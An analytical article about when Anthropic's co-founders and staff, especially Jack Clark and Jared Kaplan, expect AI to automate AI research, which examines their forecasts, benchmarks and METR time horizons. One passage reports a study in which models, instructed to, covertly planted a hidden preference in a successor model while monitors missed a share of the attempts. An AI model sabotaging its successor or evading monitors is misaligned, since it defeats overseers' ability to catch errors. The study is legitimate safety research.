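# When Anthropic's co-founders and staff, other than its chief executive, expect transformative AI

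## The people, the company's official forecast and the events being dated

Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have publicly said when they expect AI to match human experts, take over AI research or start improving itself. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline, and they use "transformative AI" loosely for AI that would change science and the economy about as much as industrialisation did. The best-known timeline at the company belongs to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His colleagues' timelines are about different events and vary in confidence, but they are easily mistaken for a single company view.

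### Anthropic and the speakers

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops and sells the Claude AI models. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded it in 2021 with a group of colleagues from OpenAI. Contrary Research names eight founders, including the Amodeis, while Palazzolo, writing for The Information, counts seven. Palazzolo put the staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, so at least nine in ten employees had joined in the previous two and a half years. The company had gone public by late November 2026.

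Jack Clark ran Anthropic's policy work until March 2026. He was previously a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile on the website of the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. He still writes Import AI, a newsletter with more than 100,000 readers. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) that on 11 March 2026 the company made him head of public benefit and put him in charge of the new Anthropic Institute. Sarah Heck took over public policy. The Institute studies the risks of AI and its effects on society, and its work includes forecasting AI progress.

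Jared Kaplan, a physicist who came from Johns Hopkins University, is chief science officer. Ben Mann and Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger lead Anthropic Labs, the unit that tries out new products, according to Gend's *Anthropic reshuffles exec team to expand ‘Labs’ incubator*. Among Anthropic's other founders, Daniela Amodei is president, Sam McCandlish is chief architect and works on the first, largest stage of model training, and Chris Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. labindex, a directory of AI companies, lists Tom Brown as chief compute officer.

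### The official forecast

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI, its term for a level of AI defined below, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post's wording is more confident, and its window ends months earlier. On the submission's opening page, Anthropic made the firmest of the three claims but allowed more time, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.

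In late 2025, the AI safety research group Redwood Research tried to establish exactly what Anthropic's official forecast was in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official timeline and gave Anthropic some credit for having one. It noted that Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast still stood. Because Anthropic had never given a probability, Redwood assumed the company meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood's own estimate was 6%. It also cautioned that the official forecast might not be the view of most employees.

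Redwood then worked backwards from the forecast to interim milestones. If the forecast were on course, Anthropic's research engineers would be working about five times faster by September 2026, and AI would be doing virtually all of their engineering by December. This was Redwood's reconstruction, which nobody at Anthropic had endorsed, but it gives a point of comparison.

The best evidence of Anthropic's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI-assisted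 work, not fully autonomous work. The pace of model improvement is different from the speed at which an engineer works, and outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. But research still depended on people in October, which is hard to reconcile with powerful AI in "late 2026". Reaching it by early 2027, the end of the forecast window, would require a very large jump within a few months.

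Anthropic's later wording is vaguer. When it launched the Institute in March 2026, it predicted "far more dramatic progress" over the next two years and wrote that extremely powerful AI "is coming far sooner than many think", but gave no date for it.

### What the dates are dates for

Anthropic's staff don't all forecast the same event. The table gives the meanings that apply throughout.

| Event | What has to be true |
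|---|---|
| AI doing most white-collar work | AI systems do most of the tasks in jobs that people do at a computer |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do the work of developing new AI, and no human is needed |
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds the next |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI matches people across most intellectual work; each speaker sets the bar differently |
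| Powerful AI | AI exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies |
| Superintelligence | AI is well beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work |

The definition of powerful AI changed slightly between documents. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The company's 2025 submission requires only "matching or exceeding" a Nobel winner and omits the number of copies and the speed, but keeps Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In both versions, the system can use a computer as a remote worker would and can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a digital connection.

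Some of these events can be ranked by how capable the AI must be. Redwood Research concluded that a system matching Amodei's description of powerful AI could automate virtually all AI research, virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If that is right, anyone who forecasts powerful AI by some date is also forecasting the automation of AI research by then. Superintelligence requires more than powerful AI, since being "well beyond the best humans" is harder than beating a Nobel laureate. AGI has no fixed place in the order, because some speakers may use the term for something well short of powerful AI and others for nearly the same thing.

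It is harder to say whether AI would automate white-collar work or AI research first. In Redwood's reconstruction, AI research comes first because companies train their models hardest on code and on their own problems, and performance elsewhere lags until the faster research helps it catch up. But an AI could plausibly handle most invoices, contracts and slide decks while people still ran the research, because a great deal of office work is more routine than deciding which experiment to run next. Current models look weakest at that kind of judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations in November 2026, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

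Predictions about white-collar work also differ in whether they date what AI could do or what it will actually be doing. Before AI does the work it is capable of, employers have to adopt it, the law has to allow it and there have to be enough chips. Redwood guessed that, even with powerful AI, the available computing power might cover only somewhat more than a quarter of the white-collar work in America that people can do remotely. Someone who says AI "could do" most office jobs by 2028 may therefore expect it to take them on several years later than someone who says it "will be doing" them by 2028.

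The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion. Full automation of AI research makes it possible but doesn't guarantee runaway progress. Redwood counts research as fully automated if AI alone keeps up the pace that people would have set, and a shortage of chips could hold research near that pace. Some people also use the term for something much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own use of AI agents, defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", and by that definition it began some time ago.

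Anthropic has set its own threshold, which falls between the two. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company watches for the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's central estimate in the autumn was that the overall pace had doubled, with about 80% of the speed-up coming from AI, which puts the company close to the threshold. This threshold is much lower than full automation, because people can still be doing a lot of the research when the company reaches it.

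### Four kinds of statement

The forecasts are also different kinds of claim. Clark puts the probability of an AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Mann's median date for transformative AI is about 2028, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Anthropic's submission to the White House states only how early such AI "could come". Kaplan's best-known forecast is that, some time between 2027 and 2030, people will have to decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves.

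A median is the date by which an event has a 50% probability of happening, so Clark's and Mann's statements are fairly easy to convert into each other if they are about the same event. The other two can't be converted.

"Could come in 2028" is a weaker claim than "50% by 2028". A forecaster who gives powerful AI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 can honestly say that it could come in 2028, but so can one who gives it a 10% chance by then and has a median of 2040. A listener who takes the second forecaster to mean even odds by the end of 2028 has multiplied her probability by five and moved her median forward by twelve years. A chance "by" the end of 2028 also differs from a chance "in" 2028, because it includes earlier years. For example, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 might consist of 20% for 2027 and 30% for 2028.

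No outcome can refute a statement that powerful AI "could" arrive by a given date, but a 50% forecast can be scored once the date has passed, although a single result may not settle much. If Anthropic did mean 50%, it gave powerful AI a 50% chance of failing to appear on time, while Redwood gave that outcome 94%. A miss would therefore favour Redwood by slightly less than two to one. If powerful AI does appear on time, the evidence would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one, because Redwood gave that only a 6% chance. Redwood also noted that a calibrated 50% forecast is often wrong and that nobody should change their mind very far because of one miss, but it asked the people who made the prediction to admit the miss if it comes.

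A decision date is the least precise of the four as a forecast of technology. It implies that the speaker expects AI to be capable enough by then to make the choice real, but it doesn't indicate how likely people are to say yes or how likely the result is to work.

### Time horizons

Much of the argument over these dates relies on METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, not how long the AI can run by itself. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure,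 OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This is the last usable figure for an Anthropic model on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with too few failures to locate its limit. In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The 12-hour estimate may also be too high. In March METR (2026) examined the uncertainty in its human timings and thought that correcting for it might cut the best models' horizons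 by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would bring Opus 4.6 down to a little over eight hours.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR has since begun to address the ceiling. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that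 models were weaker at work requiring judgment.

Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a score that a computer can check. METR compares its human timings to what a new hire or freelancer with no background in the project would need, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's working day. OpenAI's figures for its own research show that in October 2026 its agents finished an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures cover different models from Anthropic's and use a different method from METR's, but they put the length of real research task that agents finish half the time at a few hours at most, well below the 12 hours that METR's tests gave an older model in February.

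## Jack Clark: AI that builds its own successor, probably by the end of 2028

In *Import AI 455*, an essay dated 4 May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involved at "60%+" by the end of 2028, meaning an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This forecast is among the easiest at Anthropic to score, because it gives a probability, a date and a description of the event. Clark didn't expect such a system in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two somebody might show a model training its successor from start to finish. He was confident of this only for models behind the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and involve a great many people.

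Near the end of the essay, Clark gave the figure as "~60%" and described the event differently, as a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". This wording is stricter because it requires a frontier model that can do the job, not one that plausibly could, but looser because training a model is only part of building one. Neither wording requires the successor to be better than the model that made it. So Clark is forecasting the full automation of AI research, and he thinks recursive self-improvement would follow.

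Three days later he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the event was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, and that he expected the trend behind it to speed up.

### What the numbers imply

Clark said, "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." He could have meant a 30% chance during 2027 alone or by the end of that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* interprets this as "by 2027". The two readings are nearly equivalent because he didn't expect AI to build its own successor in 2026.

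If the chance is 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, then 2028 itself accounts for the other 30 points. Suppose 2027 passes without the event. There was a 70% chance of getting that far, so the chance that it happens in 2028 becomes

0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. Somebody who shares Clark's numbers and reaches January 2028 with nothing to show for it should therefore think that 2028 will probably go by without it too. The "+" in "60%+" matters here. If Clark's real figure for the end of 2028 is 65%, the chance for 2028 rises to 50%.

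If the 30 percentage points for 2028 are spread evenly over the year, the median date is roughly the end of August 2028.

If AI hasn't built its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark thinks this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", which people will have to fix by inventing something new. This view is unusual, because most forecasters who gave an event a 43% chance in one year would give it a decent chance in the next. Clark's remaining 40% mostly reflects the possibility that the current approach is inadequate. Because he says so in advance, it would be harder for him to explain a miss as a short delay.

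### How the argument runs

Clark says he reached this view from public information, mainly research papers and the products that AI companies have released. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can already do most of the engineering that goes into building AI.
2. Most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering, and very little of it needs a brilliant idea.
3. The tasks that AI can complete keep getting longer, so it can string more of this engineering together without help.
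4. Companies are spending heavily to automate AI research.

He concludes that AI can push itself forward even if it is uncreative, though more slowly than if it had ideas of its own.

Clark thinks AI can already automate a vast share of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety". He says it isn't clear how much of AI research it can automate, because research may need skills that engineering doesn't.

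### The tests he cites

Most of the essay is evidence that AI can do the engineering. The main tests are these, with the scores that Clark reports.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Result Clark cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real faults that people reported in software projects | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| METR's time horizon | Complete tasks, mostly in software, that take people a known time | About 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
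| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by training them further | None given | 25% to 28% (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026); people score 51% |
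| Anthropic's speed-up task | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

Clark calls SWE-bench a "reliable proxy" for coding skill, but it had lost much of its value before he wrote. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version that AI companies usually report and probably the source of the 93.9%. According to another article in The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

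That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30, so if Mythos Preview took this version of the test, it must have passed at least 50 problems with faulty tests. Some of those passes may be fair, because a bad test can reject one correct solution and accept another. But a model that had memorized the published fixes would gain the most on these problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

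The claim that AI can write software still holds up fairly well. In *Import AI 482* and the issues leading up to it, Clark followed a harder test called ProgramBench, in which the AI gets a finished program and its documentation and has to rebuild the program from scratch. When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, no model fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 could fully rebuild 37 of them (18.5%), and it passed more than 95% of the checks on 70.5% of the programs. Clark expects models to max out the test by the end of 2027.

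Clark gives more weight to METR's time horizon than METR does. He lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. He also cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thinks it isn't unreasonable to expect 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would take about three doublings in ten months. METR's cautions about the 12-hour figure apply here too.

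The bigger problem is that Clark treats the number as the time that AI systems can work independently, and concludes that people can trust them with tasks that would take a person tens of hours. A system still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and more often on longer ones, so few managers would trust it with such work. Clark is more convincing when he says that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments.

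CORE-Bench and MLE-Bench cover more of this routine work. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's own code and has to install the right software, run the code and find the answers in the output. This work is tedious and takes up researchers' time. One of CORE-Bench's creators declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. Clark discusses it under the heading of implementing entire papers, but solving it doesn't show that an AI can work from the paper alone. MLE-Bench uses contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. The score is the share of contests in which the AI would have won at least a bronze medal. In every contest, the organisers have already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided what counts as success.

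PostTrainBench comes closest to what Clark is forecasting. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An AI agent gets a raw model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and tries to raise its score on one test, such as one in mathematics or coding. The human score is the one achieved by the version each model's developer released, so it represents very good professional work.

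Clark describes the result as about half of the human "uplift", but the figures he gives are about half of the human score. The two differ if the raw models could already answer some of the questions. If they had scored 10% before this training, for example, people would have added 41 points and agents 15 to 18, or around 40% as much. Agents have since come closer to people on FrontierML, a newer test in which they can spend up to $200 on training. Opus 5.5 scored 58.8 points on it, against 66.1 for a human researcher.

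Anthropic's speed-up task showed the largest gains. The speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, with Opus 4.5 reaching 16.5 times and Opus 4.6 reaching 30 in between. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, but we can't infer from this how far an expert would get in a month. The task uses a small model on ordinary processors, and its starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Frontier companies train on thousands of specialised chips, and their engineers have already made many of the easy improvements, so a fiftyfold gain on the task doesn't imply anything close to a fiftyfold saving on a real training run.

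Clark also cites evidence that has no single score. AI systems now write kernels, the low-level code that runs operations such as matrix multiplication efficiently on a particular chip, and Meta uses AI to generate them for its own infrastructure. Clark concedes that AI is unusually well suited to writing kernels because a computer can easily check the result. In an Anthropic experiment, a team of AI agents beat the company's baseline on the AI safety problem of how to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He notes that the experiment was small and that the method didn't carry over to a production model. Products such as Claude Code also let one AI agent direct several others, which he considers an early form of management.

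Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. This works when the flaws are unrelated and tend to cancel out, but most of these tests share the flaw that somebody else has chosen the problem and a computer can check the answer. They could therefore all overstate how good AI is at work where neither is true, and adding more tests of the same kind won't correct for that.

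### The companies trying to do it

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and later said it had met that goal by its own measurements. Anthropic publishes work on automating safety research, while Google DeepMind is more cautious and says only that people should automate such research "when feasible". A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research. Another, Mirendil, wants to build systems that "excel at AI R&D".

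Clark concludes from all this only that we should expect at least some progress. That seems right, but it does little to support a particular date. Money can pay for more attempts and more computing power, but if the missing ingredient is an idea nobody has had, money may not produce it quickly. Since then, one researcher at Mirendil has trained a decent coding model from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing power. Clark reckons that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. That is a big saving in labour, but his forecast requires AI to do the work without any human researchers.

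### Does AI need original ideas to improve itself?

Clark's argument depends most on the claim that most AI progress is methodical engineering, which is also the claim with the least evidence. He supports it mainly with a description of how the field works, in which researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, find a fix and scale it up again. He thinks ideas that make everything much more efficient are rare. His examples are the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the mixture of experts, which saves computing power by running only part of a model on each input. He quotes Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

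Researchers also need judgment about which experiments to run. Clark thinks AI can replace much of that judgment by trying many variations, as programs that search for better neural network designs did years ago.

Clark acknowledges evidence against his forecast, writing that "AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas". In one of his more hopeful examples, a team of mathematicians used a Gemini model to try to solve around 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. They came up with 13 solutions and considered one interesting, tentatively describing the problem it solved as "slightly non-trivial". In another case, researchers proved a new result with "very substantial input" from Google's AI tools, but people were closely involved. Clark also allows that mathematics and computer science may be unusually easy for AI to contribute to.

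Clark also raises Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in 2016 in the second game of its win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts thought no person would have played it. Clark points out that it is still the standard example of machine creativity ten years later, because no more impressive insight has replaced it. He calls this a "weakly bearish signal". It seems to me a stronger signal than that against forecasts built on benchmark growth, since AI improved enormously on nearly everything else in those ten years.

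Clark's conclusion is also in tension with his dates. He argues that AI can advance itself without being creative, but he doesn't expect this in 2027 because AI research has "some requirement for creativity and heterodox insights". An uncreative AI can't do all of the research if that requirement is real, and if it isn't, he has given no reason to wait until 2028.

The two claims are consistent only if they are about different things. An uncreative AI might use known methods to build a slightly better version of itself, while large improvements would still need new ideas. Clark's definition arguably counts the first case, which makes his 60% estimate easier to defend. The consequences that worry him mostly depend on continued improvement. He expects models to become creative enough for that as companies scale them up, but none of his benchmarks measures whether this is happening.

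In a later BBC interview, covered in TRT Haber's *Teknoloji şirketinden uyarı*, Clark said that Anthropic was now limited more by its ability to come up with good ideas than by its ability to do the engineering. He also said that there was no evidence yet that AI could be truly creative. Claude was then writing 80% of the code behind Claude, and he thought it could be writing all of it within two years.

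Ideas become the limit once AI does the engineering. Suppose engineering takes 90% of the time on a research project, and people spend the rest choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI made the engineering instant, the project would go ten times faster. With Edison's 99%, it would go a hundred times faster. Either speedup would transform the industry, but people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

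Clark's best reply is that AI can make up for some missing insight by trying thousands of variations where a person would try ten. This should work well when experiments are cheap, but much less well when the only real test of an idea is a frontier training run. He accepts that frontier models will be harder to automate because they are so expensive. He has also reported more impressive mathematics since May, including an AI-generated proof of a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008, though his warning that mathematics may be an exception still applies.

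### Errors that compound over generations

Clark thinks that a system able to build its own successor would be dangerous even if each step went almost perfectly. In his example, a technique for keeping AI aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, is 99.9% accurate. If each generation builds the next and the errors accumulate, accuracy falls to 95.12% after 50 generations (0.999 to the 50th power). Clark gives 60.5% for 500 generations, though the correct figure is 60.6%. Accuracy would fall below half after 693 generations.

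The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. At 99% accuracy, it takes only 50 generations to get down to 60.5%.

"99.9% accurate" is ambiguous here. It could mean that each successor has a 99.9% chance of keeping the intended goals, in which case there is about a 5% chance that something has gone wrong by the 50th generation. Or it could mean that 99.9% of the system's behaviour stays as intended each time, in which case about 5% of the behaviour has certainly gone wrong by then. The calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs errors along the way. The danger also depends on how often a new generation is built, since 500 generations would take 125 years at four a year but less than ten years at one a week.

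Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, has since studied how such errors might go undetected. Its researchers asked models to help train a successor while secretly carrying out a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden preference in the new model. Clark reported that the models achieved the side task in 180 of 374 runs, or 48%. AI monitors set to raise a false alarm on only 2% of innocent runs caught between 56% and 81% of the successful attempts. The researchers had told the models to misbehave, so this doesn't show that a model would do so by itself, but it does suggest that people can't assume they will catch every error before it reaches the next generation.

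### The predictions from Oxford

On 20 May 2026, Clark gave a lecture at Oxford, the second in an annual series (Institute for Ethics in AI, *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic*). The text, which he published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), lists predictions with a month for each.

| Due | Prediction | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be highly relevant to scientific progress and potentially to the spread of bioweapons risks | Hard to say, since "highly relevant" and "potentially" fit many outcomes |
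| April 2027 | People and an AI system together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | A prize, which could come decades later |
| November 2027 | Autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars in revenue, and several companies of people and AI earn hundreds of millions to billions | Company accounts, and agreement on what "autonomous" means |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin to do useful work with human tradespeople | Robots working on real jobs |
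| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors autonomously | A demonstration without human help |

Clark's prediction for November 2026 has already come due, but it is weak evidence of his accuracy because it was arguably already true when he made it. His prediction about autonomous companies will be a better test. It includes a number, it comes due a year before his main forecast, and an AI that can't run a modest business without help probably couldn't run a research laboratory.

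Clark gave no probabilities in this list, so it presents successor-building AI as something that will happen, though he had put the chance at about 60% two weeks earlier. Elsewhere in the lecture he said that it "could happen within the next two years, and possibly sooner", which would mean by May 2028. News coverage repeated the most confident version. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says Clark predicted that AI would be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028, and that passage doesn't mention a 40% chance that it won't. The article also gives the earnings of AI-run companies as "millions", where Clark's text gives tens of millions.

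In the lecture, Clark gives some evidence from inside Anthropic that is not in the May essay. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code and were giving the work to Opus 4.6 and checking what it produced. In the safety experiment described above, one person set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research. Clark expects this arrangement to become normal.

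This is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic works, but it also shows how much people still do there. Clark describes staff moving into a "verification layer" that checks the AI's output, and very experienced people have become more valuable because they can imagine better projects. Research with no human involved would have to do without their checking and their ideas. But Clark also says that people often slow the AI systems down, so the company has a reason to remove them from the process as soon as it can.

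Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, a newsletter on AI, made the lecture a top pick. The writer found the events of the past five years most consistent with Clark's view of the technology, but called the uncertainty "uncomfortably large". The writer disagreed with Clark about how to prepare, wanting governments to lay the groundwork for a halt in case one became necessary, but did not dispute his 60% estimate.

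### What he has said since

Clark gave the same date more loosely in June. At a live event in New York, he said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and, according to Wisdom of Crowds, that he would name 2028 if pressed. Later that month, Gillespie (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder*, interviewed him for Reason magazine on subjects including AI building itself without human input. Clark told him that AI systems were now "co-creating science at the frontier" of biology, mathematics, physics and medicine. This was a bolder claim than in May, when he had seen "very preliminary signs", mainly in mathematics and computer science. His practical examples were still of routine work, such as the makers of Ozempic using AI to cut the time for processing and formatting clinical trial results from about two months to a week.

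In October, Clark said that "the singularity is here" in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, whereas people often use the word for the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control. The period he describes could begin while people are still directing all of the research, so his statement doesn't mean that his 2028 forecast has already come true.

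The $44 trillion in the headline comes from an extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled, and isn't his forecast either. In that scenario, the American economy grows by 43% from $30.77 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9% a year.

At the same meetings, Clark called for AI companies to pace frontier development and to build and share ways of slowing it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). He had also joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a 22-author paper that urged governments to legislate against an "intelligence explosion". If companies or governments did slow development, the end of 2028 could pass without an AI that builds its own successor, and Clark's rule that a miss would point to a fundamental deficiency in the current approach would not apply.

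## Jared Kaplan: a decision about self-improving AI between 2027 and 2030

Clark thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Jared Kaplan told The Guardian that between 2027 and 2030, people could have to decide whether to let it do so (Booth, 2025, *'Ultimate risk': AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*). He called this "the biggest decision" and "in some ways the ultimate risk". He said that letting AI systems train themselves to become more powerful could start a beneficial "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next, or could be the moment when people lose control.

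Booth opens the article by saying humanity will have to decide "by 2030", but later says the decision "could come" between 2027 and 2030, which is a much weaker claim. Both are Booth's paraphrases, so it isn't clear how firmly Kaplan meant the forecast. Booth also treats AGI and superintelligence as nearly the same thing, which leaves unclear how capable Kaplan thinks AI will be when the decision comes.

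In the same interview, Kaplan predicted that AI would be doing "most white-collar work" in two to three years, between December 2027 and December 2028. He probably meant that AI would be able to do the work by then, even if people were still doing it. He also said that progress "could all plateau", though he didn't expect it to. He gave no probability for a plateau, so we can't compare his doubts with Clark's.

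### His other dates

Kaplan's dates for human-level AI moved earlier between 2024 and 2025. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk at the physics laboratory CERN, Kaplan (2024) proposed to explain why AI might plausibly do theoretical physics research better than people by the end of the decade. By 1 April 2025 he thought human-level AI was likely in two to three years instead of by 2030, according to the episode notes for Exponential View's *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (2025). A week later he spoke at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics. That talk was titled *Human Level AI by 2030* (Kaplan, 2025), the same title as the CERN talk but without the question mark.

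In January 2026, Kaplan gave a 50% chance that AI would largely replace theoretical physicists within about three years (Wolchover, 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*).

| When he said it | Event | Strength of the claim | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI is better than people at theoretical physics research | Plausible | By the end of the decade |
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | Likely | April 2027 to April 2028 |
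| December 2025 | AI does most white-collar work | No probability | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| December 2025 | People decide whether AI may train itself | "Could come" | 2027 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | AI largely replaces theoretical physicists | 50% | By about January 2029 |

Kaplan said "two to three years" in both April and December 2025. If he had roughly the same level of AI in mind both times, his predicted date moved back by eight months. He may not have, because "human-level" could be a lower or a higher bar than most office work. Repeating the same interval would keep pushing the date back, so it will be worth checking whether he still says "two to three years" in 2027.

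One reply to Kaplan's physics forecast also applies to his other forecasts. In 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a physicist accepts for the sake of argument that in three years AI could write papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, who supervised Kaplan's PhD, but argues that AI would still replace theorists only if somebody chose to replace them.

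### What a decision window claims

Kaplan expects that, some time between 2027 and 2030, AI will be good enough at AI research for companies to consider letting it train its successors, and that people will still be able to refuse. There will be nothing to decide if AI can't do the research by the end of 2030, or if companies have already handed the research over without noticing.

Neither part requires powerful AI to arrive in those years. If people face the choice in 2028 and refuse to let AI improve itself, Kaplan would have been right, but powerful AI might arrive a decade later through research that people direct, or might never arrive. People might also agree and be disappointed by the results.

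Some invented numbers show how far apart the two forecasts can be. Say there is an 80% chance that the choice arises by the end of 2030, a 50% chance that people then say yes, and a 50% chance that self-training produces powerful AI within two years of a yes. The chance of getting powerful AI this way by the end of 2032 is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

or 20%. Someone with these numbers would be confident in Kaplan's window and would still think that self-training probably won't produce powerful AI by 2032.

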